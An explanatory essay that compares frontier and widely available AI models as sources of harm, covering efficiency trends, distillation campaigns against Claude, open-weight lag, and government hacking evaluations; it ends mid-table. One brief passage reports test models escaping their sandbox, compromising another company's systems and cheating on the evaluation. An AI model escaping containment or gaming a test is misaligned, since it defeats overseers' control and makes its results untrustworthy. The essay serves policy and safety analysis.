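# Whether the most advanced AI models or cheap, widely available ones determine AI's real-world impact

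## The two views and what they disagree about

People who work on AI risk disagree about which models affect the world most. Much safety research and proposed regulation focuses on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. A rival view holds that most effects, including harmful ones, come from cheaper models that many people can obtain and adapt. People who think frontier models matter most will want to watch a handful of companies, while those who hold the rival view will worry more about software already on thousands of hard drives.

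### Terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends mostly on its parameters (also called weights), which are numbers, often billions of them, set by training rather than by hand. During training, the developer feeds the model huge quantities of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters whenever the model gets something wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and requires tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Running a finished model costs far less per use, and a small one can run on a laptop.

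Developers release models in two main ways. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's service, so the developer can monitor their use or cut off their access. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it. Both kinds may come with safeguards, such as training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

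A model usually runs inside software called a scaffold, which gives it tools such as a web browser, splits up its task and checks its output. The same model can therefore achieve much more with one scaffold than with another.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the means they already had. It depends on the task as much as on the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports two results that illustrate this. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for producing a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a trial where 153 people did laboratory work, frontier models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed it.

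### The frontier view

The frontier view starts with who gets a capability first, because nobody can misuse a capability that does not exist yet. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that this is usually whoever spends the most on computing power for training. As chips and algorithms improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more people can do it. They call this the access effect. The same improvements let the biggest spenders achieve more with their existing budgets, which is the performance effect. The leaders therefore stay ahead while others reach the leaders' earlier level, and a new dangerous ability will usually appear first in a leader's model.

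For a while, then, a few companies decide what happens to a new capability. They can test for it, build safeguards against it, keep the model in-house, or publish the parameters, which nobody can undo. Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and test, and that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully they train it and whether they will hold it back. He had already proposed a law along these lines in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It would require independent testers to examine every model above a threshold of training compute for four risks (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and it would let the government block a release. Amodei's company sells frontier models,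 which is a reason to read him with some care, though it would be among the first companies bound by his rules.

The diffusion view also has trouble answering the argument that a very capable model can do damage without having outside users or being copied or leaked. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

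### The diffusion view

The diffusion view depends on how much a better model improves performance on a given task. Once a model can write a convincing scam email, for example, a better model may add little. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Their example is software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Once the leading models reach the ceiling, they stop improving at the task and cheap models catch up. If most harmful tasks have low ceilings, the number of people with a good-enough model matters more than the quality of the best one. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, holds that existing models are already capable enough to be useful to attackers.

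Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND makes a detailed case in *Small models, big threats* (2026). He took historical cases of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, deepfakes and spear-phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular victim) and broke each into the texts, images and audio clips it would need. He then measured the computing power each item takes and ran simulations with a range of values for the quantities he was unsure of. Consumer-grade hardware could produce the content for nearly all the campaigns. Ten older data-centre chips, which together cost thousands of dollars on eBay, would be enough even for his upper estimates.

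Puri then asked whether regulators could lower the amount of computing power at which their rules begin to apply. Each of the legitimate workloads he measured, including protein structure prediction and the transcription of customer calls, needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. A threshold low enough to cover any of those campaigns would therefore also cover all of the legitimate workloads.

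All this shows only that hardware is no obstacle. Puri assumed models of under 30 billion parameters and concedes that their ability to carry such campaigns through is not fully proven, though he cites an experiment in which models of only 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. A second argument for the view, which needs no simulation, is that holding back the next frontier model does nothing about the models people have already downloaded.

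### Three questions

People disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Some ask which models cause the most harm now, others which could cause the worst harm, and others where extra effort would prevent the most harm.

A person can consistently believe that cheap voice-cloning tools do the most damage this year, that the worst case is a frontier model helping someone build a biological weapon, and that the next million dollars should go to companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, a measure that doesn't apply to AI models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, makes a similar distinction. It would aim new preventive rules at the large frontier developers, while noting that many foreseeable misuses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal.

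Even the first question is hard to answer, because crime totals don't separate the harm AI causes from the harm that would have happened without it. Puri, for example, quotes an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email scams in 2023, which includes scams that didn't use AI.

### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement:

**expected yearly harm = actors with access and motive × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success**

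"Expected" here means the average over many possible years, most of which may differ greatly from it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses these four factors to estimate annual losses from cyberattacks.

Roughly, progress at the frontier raises the last two factors and diffusion raises the first two. Better models can matter so much because of how they affect the chance of success. Murray and colleagues treat an attack as a series of steps that must all work, so they multiply the chances of the steps together. As an invented example, suppose an attack has five steps and an attacker has a 40% chance at each. The whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time. If the chance at each step rises to 80%, it succeeds about 33% of the time. Doubling the chance at each step makes the attack 32 times as likely to succeed, an improvement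 that isn't possible for a crime with one easy step.

The figures in the next table are invented too.

| | Actors | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fraud | 10,000 | 10 | 1% | $50,000 | $50 million |
| Rare attack, few able to try | 5 | 1 | 1% | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Rare attack after the capability spreads | 500 | 1 | 1% | $10 billion | $50 billion |

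Both camps can cite the last row as support. The chance of success, and so the product, would be near zero without a frontier model that made the attack feasible, and the figure would have stayed at $500 million without diffusion. Because the factors multiply, neither can be singled out as the cause of the $50 billion.

The row also rests on the questionable assumption that the 495 newcomers are as competent as the original five. In CSIS's analogy, an actor's existing money, materials and expertise are rungs on a ladder, and AI adds some of the missing ones. A state laboratory starts near the top and a novice near the bottom. If each newcomer had a 0.01% chance of success instead of 1%, the total after the spread would be about $1 billion, a fiftieth of the figure in the table. The difference depends entirely on how much the model helps people who start with little.

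The answer to the third question also depends on how much of each harm a programme could prevent. A programme that cut the fraud in the table by a fifth would save $10 million a year. One that kept 100 of the 500 actors from getting the rare capability would save $10 billion a year if it worked. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, its expected saving would also be $10 million a year.

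Actual risk estimates don't divide neatly between the factors. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one of them, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates for all nine. The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine, and no single factor consistently drove the increase. Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, because the human experts' estimates of the increase were much larger than the language models' for the one attack that both groups assessed. They also assumed that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, so their results provide little evidence about who will get access, which is much of what the two views dispute.

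The formula treats a thousand losses of $50,000 as equal to a 0.5% chance of losing $10 billion, though many people would not consider them equal. It also suits misuse better than loss of control, where the "actor" is the model itself.

### Why past harm cannot settle it

Past damage alone can mislead about which models pose the most risk, because a rare attack may not have succeeded yet. In the invented figures, five actors each attempt such an attack once a year with a 1% chance of success, so no attack would succeed in about 60% of decades. Recorded losses in such a decade would be about $500 million from fraud and none from the rare attack, even though the rare attack's expected losses were ten times as large.

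The real-world record has other gaps. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers do not publish their failures, and Puri notes that reports of AI-assisted crime rarely name the model the criminals used. Safeguards also make the record harder to interpret, because if a developer withholds a dangerous model and no harm follows, the caution may have worked or may have been unnecessary.

Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Rules made early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. Amodei recalls facing this dilemma in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic thought AI might one day help make biological weapons but could not say what form the danger would take, so it supported only disclosure rules.

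The absence of the rare attack so far is consistent with the frontier view, but we would also see no attack if one were impossible. If no record can count against an argument, people can use it to defend weak predictions as well as strong ones. Committing to numerical predictions that can turn out wrong helps avoid this problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper to the cyberattack study, argues for such numbers because claims that use words such as "significantly" are much harder to falsify than an estimate in dollars. Uplift trials also help because they test one factor without waiting for a disaster.

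### Successive stages of one process

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they partly describe different stages in the spread of the same capability. Pilz and colleagues describe a sequence in which only the largest spenders have a new capability at first. Companies with moderate budgets can reproduce it later, and eventually small groups and individuals can too, by which time the leaders have moved on. The frontier view is about the start of this sequence, and the diffusion view is about the end. Publishing a model's parameters shortens the sequence to a day.

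Much of the dispute can be seen as a disagreement about how long capabilities take to spread from the most advanced models to widely available ones, and what people do in that time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by less than a year. Decisions about the most advanced models can shape the harm that comes later if defenders are able to use such a period well; otherwise, they mostly affect when that harm occurs.

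Some harms skip the early stage. DeepNude, a 2019 app that turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes, used a lightweight image model that ran on accessible hardware, and Puri reports that clones of it still circulate. Specialised scientific models can also need little computation from the beginning. According to Pilz and colleagues, training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from the same year. They expect that similar tools could play a crucial role in the development of biological weapons. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would not have covered either model.

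## Why a capability that was expensive becomes cheap

Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues attribute falls like this to two trends. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Researchers also found better algorithms, which halved the computation required for that accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Over four years, the two trends together would cut the cost roughly 160-fold, which is close to the actual 200-fold fall.

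### Two effects of one improvement

Pilz and colleagues describe the relationship between money and performance in two steps. Spending *i* dollars on training buys an amount of computation *b* = f_h(*i*), where f_h depends on the available hardware. That computation produces a model with performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a depends on the algorithms. Together, *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)). Both functions rise over time, so every level of spending produces higher performance than it did before.

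As training becomes more efficient, reaching a given level of performance costs less (the access effect), and a given budget produces a more capable model (the performance effect). So anything that helps a newcomer train last year's model will normally also help the leader train a better one.

Performance here means a measured number, such as how well a model predicts the next word in a text. It tends to improve smoothly, but a capability, such as solving coding problems, can appear abruptly when performance passes some threshold. Pilz and colleagues describe a sequence in which the largest spenders gain the capability first and individuals last, each group when its own models cross that threshold. The simple version of their model of this sequence assumes that every group's budget stays the same.

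The leaders' budgets have been growing. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in a November 2026 entry in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Leaders also keep their best methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's. Growing budgets and secrecy both make the leaders' advantage larger than the simple model with constant budgets implies.

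The most advanced model's advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. The ceiling can be practical as well as technical. For example, an app that recognises a fixed list of voice commands gains nothing from a model that also understands rare words. Even then, the early leader may keep its customers through what economists call winner-takes-all effects, such as when it builds its chatbot into a search engine that people already use. That protects the leader's profits, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster from using a cheaper model that works equally well.

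Direct contests are different because success depends on being better than the opponent. In financial trading or a lawsuit, a small lead can be worth a great deal, and a model that was good enough last year may lose this year.

### A worked example

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and efficiency triples each year. The cost falls to about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four. A leader who keeps spending $100 million has nine times the effective compute after two years, meaning that matching the result with today's methods would take nine times as much computation. If the leader also triples its spending each year, it has 81 times the effective compute after two years.

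The answer is very sensitive to the rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after two years | Cost after four years | Years until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | $39 million | $15 million | 9.8 |
| 3× | $11 million | $1.2 million | 4.2 |
| 10× | $1 million | $10,000 | 2.0 |
| 50× | $40,000 | $16 | 1.2 |

The $16 in the bottom row is not a realistic price for training a frontier-grade model. The table includes that row because 50× is within the range that serious researchers give, which shows how uncertain their estimates are.

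### How fast efficiency improves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study estimating that better algorithms improve efficiency by a factor of two to six each year. Epoch AI's newer *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about ten, with an 80% chance that the factor is between two and 50, but notes that the guess might be different on another day. This estimate includes better training data as well as better algorithms but excludes cheaper chips, so costs in dollars should fall somewhat faster. The threefold rate in the worked example therefore looks cautious.

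Most of the uncertainty comes from separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 test results from 179 models to place every model on a single scale of capability. It then estimates how much capability extra compute adds, using families of Meta's Llama models whose members share a training recipe but differ in size. Each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 points. Frontier models were improving by 0.297 points a year beyond what their growing compute explained. Matching that improvement with compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate depends on the family used, with Llama 2 alone giving a factor of four and Llama 3.1 alone giving 20.

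Other methods widen the range. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks over time the least computation anyone has used to reach each capability level. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. The high estimates matter for policy because, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, limits on computing power would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

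An average rate may also mislead about who benefits. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as training runs grow. The main example is the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. It cut the computation needed, compared with an older design, by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny training run and by a factor of 26 in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern holds, someone with a small budget gains much less than the average rate suggests, and the access effect is weaker than the performance effect. However, the paper extrapolates from very small experiments across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI suspects that better data also accounts for much of the progress.

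### The price of using a model

Most people never train a model but pay a developer each time they use one, and that price has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by five to ten times a year, with better algorithms contributing about a factor of three. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost between $1 and $4 in two years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token (a word or piece of a word) at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the fall varied greatly between tasks.

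The best available performance has not become cheap in the same way, because much of the progress on hard tests came from models that cost more to run. When the price of a closed model falls, more people use it, but the developer can still monitor them and ban accounts. The developer loses that control only when others can make or obtain a comparable model of their own.

### Copying methods and outputs

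A follower doesn't have to rediscover everything the leader found. OpenAI showed with its o1 model that training a model to reason at length before answering works, and several other developers did the same within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a rough estimate that DeepSeek's R1 used a tenth of o1's training computation. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating cycle in which a frontier developer pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their work, which reduces the followers' advantage.

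In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model (the teacher) many questions or tasks, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce the same text. This makes an existing capability cheaper to reproduce (an access effect). Unlike a better algorithm, it doesn't also let the leading developer go further on the same budget (a performance effect), because the leader has no stronger teacher to copy.

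The performance lost in distillation depends on the student's size and the task, though Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry body of leading developers, describes the loss as minimal. Epoch AI reports that R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing. On a mathematics test, however, the smallest student got 83.9% and R1 got 97.3%. Because a small copy can keep most of its teacher's ability at one task while losing most of it at another, distillation is more worrying for narrow harmful tasks than for those that need broad knowledge.

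### The campaigns against Claude

The largest known case involves Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says Alibaba obtained answers from Claude models to more than 151 million requests between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another pool.

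*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported Anthropic's earlier count of nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The periods overlap, so either the campaign grew quickly or Anthropic later traced more traffic to it. Anthropic also accuses several other Chinese developers. It says Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

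These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the response to the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba had not commented. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Distillation is common, but that doesn't address the charge of using thousands of fake accounts.

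### How much distillation narrows the gap

The US government takes the strongest view of distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency called it the "critical core" of Chinese developers' strategy. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the agencies named six companies and said the companies had been extracting data since at least late 2024.

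Some people who train models disagree. One is Beren, who works at Zyphra, a developer that uses distillation itself. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's transcripts are no substitute. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any reasoning examples to start from, though the process was less efficient. Beren also thinks Chinese companies could pay human experts to write examples if they lost access to American models.

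Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, takes a middle position on how much distillation matters. When Anthropic named the first three companies in February 2026, he calculated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. He estimated that the 16 million or so from Moonshot and MiniMax might have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. By August, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he thought distillation was becoming less important as reinforcement learning grew, but he still expected it to help developers entering fields where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

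At Lambert's rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, while the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's first campaign as too small, but that objection clearly doesn't apply to Alibaba's. Volume is still a poor guide to how much Alibaba benefited, because some of the exchanges may have been for engineering work rather than training, and student models sometimes get worse after training on a strong teacher model's answers.

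Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it, which seems the most reasonable reading of patchy evidence. If distillation cut the necessary compute by a factor of four, a follower would reach a given capability about 15 months sooner if efficiency triples each year, or about seven months sooner if it rises tenfold each year. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the teacher's answers, but the companies able to do that at full scale have little reason to publish the result.

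Developers can make distillation harder by withholding a model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. One company's precautions therefore achieve little if a rival offers a similar model with weaker protection. Safeguards also don't carry over to the distilled model. Anthropic says its research found that distilled models can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even from transcripts that barely mention those subjects, though it gives no figures.

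### Scaffolds and stolen models

Scaffolds spread more easily than models because they are ordinary software. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had built a system to carry out cyberattacks with little human involvement. Anthropic reported that by September 2026 anyone could download frameworks, such as PentAGI, that reproduce much of that scaffolding. People who download one of these frameworks avoid most of the design work and can connect it to better models as they appear.

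Theft could spread a capability without delay. Pilz and colleagues warn that rival companies, states or major terrorist groups might break into a leading developer and steal a model's parameters. The thief would have the complete model, possibly one the developer had judged too dangerous to release, and would have paid nothing to train it. A stolen password or access key is much less valuable, because the developer can cancel it.

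### Open weights and consumer hardware

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can avoid the cost of the original training and pay far less to adapt the model with further training. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's analysis, cites a count in which the share of new adaptations of open models that were based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. If Anthropic is right about how Alibaba trained its recent models, people may now be getting some of Claude's capabilities through adaptations of Qwen whose makers have never used Claude. American developers also train on the output of other companies' models. Thinking Machines, for example, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model.

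Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Even if users compress each parameter to four bits, a common way to shrink models with some loss of quality, the parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. A 40-billion-parameter model compressed in the same way would fit on that card, since it needs about 20 gigabytes.

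In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson compared the best models of any kind with open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, in a finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For the RTX 5090, that meant models with up to about 40 billion parameters. They used four measures: two sets of difficult exam questions (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro), an index that combines several tests, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. According to a copy of the finding on the Longterm Wiki, models running on a card that costs under $2,500 could match the best performance of six to 12 months earlier.

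Somala and Emberson caution that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. Scores for the models distilled from R1 also suggest this, since the small ones kept their performance in mathematics but lost much of it in science. The benchmarks also give little evidence of whether a small model can carry out a long task with many steps, which some of the worst misuse would require.

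More recent evidence on small models is thin. *Gemma 4 vs GPT-4o*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, reports that a free Google model that runs on a phone matched GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o's release, but the comparison relies on a single coding test. Epoch AI's later measurements put the most capable open models about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026. Those measurements cover open models of any size, so a model as large as Kimi K3 can count towards that figure even though it is far too big to run on a single graphics card.

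## How far open-weight models trail the leading ones

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models reach a given level of capability four months after a closed model first does. Other estimates from 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests, and some comes from the choice of dates.

### Calculating a lag

Researchers calculate an open model's lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high and counting the time between the two releases. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score per model. On this index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores slightly lower, at 150.00. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, at 153.45. Kimi K2.6 therefore lags by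 153 days, or about five months.

A small error in the score would change the estimated lag a lot. If K2.6 scored two points lower, it would match GPT-5 and the lag would be more than eight months. If it scored two points higher, it would match GPT-5.2 and the lag would be just over four months. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6's score is 148 to 159, so a lag estimated from any single model is very rough, and averages over several models are steadier.

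The measured lag also depends on the date of the calculation, because a model's lag is smallest on the day it is released and grows after that. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a similar index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had been out for 64 days. K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so open models were then 93 days behind.

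Developers sometimes announce a model before they publish its parameters, so the lag can be measured to either date. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the parameters for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The later date is better for questions about misuse, because the model is in effect closed until then.

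### Whether the gap is closing

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months, or about seven points on its index. Its May 2026 estimate, covering models since January, was four months and eight points. This is weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because one month is a small change for such a rough measure and Epoch revised its scores between the two estimates. OpenAI's o3 went from about 144 points to 147 while GPT-5 stayed at 150, so the gaps in points aren't directly comparable.

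Raschka's figures go back further and show no steady trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the leading models when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026.

The lag of open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' main index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to this lag, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe this forecast, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months and much of the improvement came from coding. On 3 December, Raschka reported a lag of 93 days. He used a different index from Dborin's, but open models had clearly not caught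 up.

SemiAnalysis warns against measuring every model since 2024 on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. Once all the good models score near 100% on a test, it cannot show which is ahead. A fixed set can therefore make open-weight models seem to be catching up only because the leaders' scores have little room left to rise.

### Public and private tests

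A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions are mostly secret. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open model passing the same one, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. The gap on both kinds of benchmark was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

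The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them to public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Either would raise a model's test scores without improving its other work as much. If so, the lag measured on private tests is closer to the truth, and the lag on ordinary work may be even longer, because developers also train models on the kinds of problems found in tests.

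Two other factors may exaggerate the lag on private tests. People who run these tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models so that the questions stay secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test that the comparison counts as private, which may have helped closed models reach the thresholds early.

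The comparison's method tends to give longer lags than Raschka's. An open model that improves sharply can pass several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed long before. Raschka would count only the most recent of these gaps, while the comparison can also count the older ones. This helps explain why its figures are higher than his, but not the difference between public and private tests, since the same method applies to both.

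Epoch AI found in September 2026 that open models trailed by about seven months on its own test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, compared with four months on its general index. Developers have little reason to train for the furniture test, so the larger gap fits the idea that tuning matters.

### The British tests of hacking skill

For misuse, the lag on a specific dangerous skill is more informative than an average over mathematics, science and coding. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023 and published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

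AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for those with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. At all four levels of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

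The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network. In the one AISI describes in detail, called The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in a network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, so AISI's headline range understates it.

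One possible reason for the longer lag is that small weaknesses compound over a long task, as in the invented five-step attack. A model with a 97% chance of completing each of 32 steps would have a 38% chance of finishing, while one with a 90% chance at each step would have only a 3% chance. This calculation exaggerates the effect, since a model can often retry a failed step.

Another possibility is that the open models lacked one particular skill, since GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether stalls came from a lack of hacking skill or from trouble sustaining a long plan. It also treats the longer lag on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a real company.

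### What the runs cost

A full run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies and may have paid different amounts.

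For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help a lot if V4-Pro's failures are random, but not if it always stops at the same obstacle. The saving is more certain on the short tasks, where V4-Pro was reliable and cost about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. Anyone who only needs such tasks done has little reason to pay for the better model.

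### The American assessment of GLM-5.2

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model independently. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it on 16 June. CAISI found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The hacking finding agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

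CAISI combined the tests with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))**

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that were not given exactly the same tests. An extra 400 points on CAISI's published scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a 50% chance would become a 91% chance.

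A single ability score conceals large differences between tests, as some of CAISI's results (in per cent) show:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
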